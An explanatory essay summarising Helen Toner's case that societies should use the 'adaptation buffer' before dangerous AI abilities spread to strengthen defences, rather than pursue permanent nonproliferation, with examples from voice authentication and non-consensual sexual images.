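Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, argues in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025) that developers and governments should treat delay as time to prepare. She accepts that AI could soon help people carry out catastrophic attacks, but objects to the idea that the only answer is to keep dangerous models out of the wrong hands indefinitely.

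Her argument rests on two cost trends. The cost of training the best model keeps rising, so a government can hope to monitor the few companies that can afford it. But the cost of reaching any fixed level of ability falls quickly after somebody first reaches it. In her account, a task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a good gaming chip only a couple of years later. Misuse usually depends on a fixed level of ability, such as being able to help a novice hack a power grid. She asks readers to imagine that nuclear weapons needed less uranium every year, until any large plot of land had enough in its soil. Inspectors would have to intrude on more and more people and still catch fewer of the dangerous ones.

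The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* points out that controlling nuclear weapons took a treaty, an international agency, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. That control was feasible partly because enriched uranium is a physical bottleneck, whereas copying a file of model weights involves no such bottleneck.

Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the period before a dangerous ability spreads, when people know roughly what attackers will soon be able to do and can strengthen their defences. Against cyberattacks, she suggests helping operators of critical infrastructure rework their security, building the best models into defensive software before attackers have equivalents, and planning for recovery after large attacks. For biological threats, her examples include screening DNA orders and stockpiling protective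 equipment. She presents these as sketches, since she isn't an expert in either field.

Developers can lengthen the buffer by keeping new models private for a while, which Toner supports, or by forecasting dangerous abilities sooner so that preparation starts earlier. If a developer recognises an ability three months before release and open models take four months after release to match it, defenders have seven months instead of four. Forecasting is attractive because it restricts nobody, though a vague warning is easy to ignore.

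An earlier paper, *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), treats adaptation as a complement to measures that change what AI systems can do or how widely they spread. Toner's position is similar in practice. She opposes indefinite control far more than temporary restriction, and notes that many people who call for nonproliferation, when pressed, want a delay of only a year or two.

Voice authentication is a difficult case for Toner's argument. Google's researchers warned about impersonation in June 2018, more than four and a half years before reporters got past the voice checks at their banks. Asking for something other than a voice is one of the simplest adaptations, yet banks were still enrolling voices in 2026. A long buffer achieves little if nobody is responsible for using it, and Toner could fairly reply that nobody organised the effort. She asks for ambitious, urgent projects,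 while OpenAI's advice to banks was one item in a list at the end of a blog post. Project Glasswing is closer to what she describes because it gave named organisations a specific job and the means to do it.

Toner raises several objections herself. The buffer might be too short, or the necessary changes too hard to make in time. A new technique could suddenly make already-downloaded models much better at hacking, leaving no buffer. Several threats could also arrive together. She claims only that adaptation is a better aim than permanent control, not that it will prevent every disaster. Someone who thinks a single engineered pandemic could kill millions may still want the strictest controls available for models that could help cause one, even if those controls eventually fail.

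Her argument is weaker for sexual images of private people. Software companies can patch a flaw and banks can change how they identify customers, but a teenager can't make her face harder to copy. Laws and removal requests help mostly after someone has made the picture. Delay helps people like her even if nobody uses the time to prepare, because fewer people can make such pictures while the tools are hard to get.
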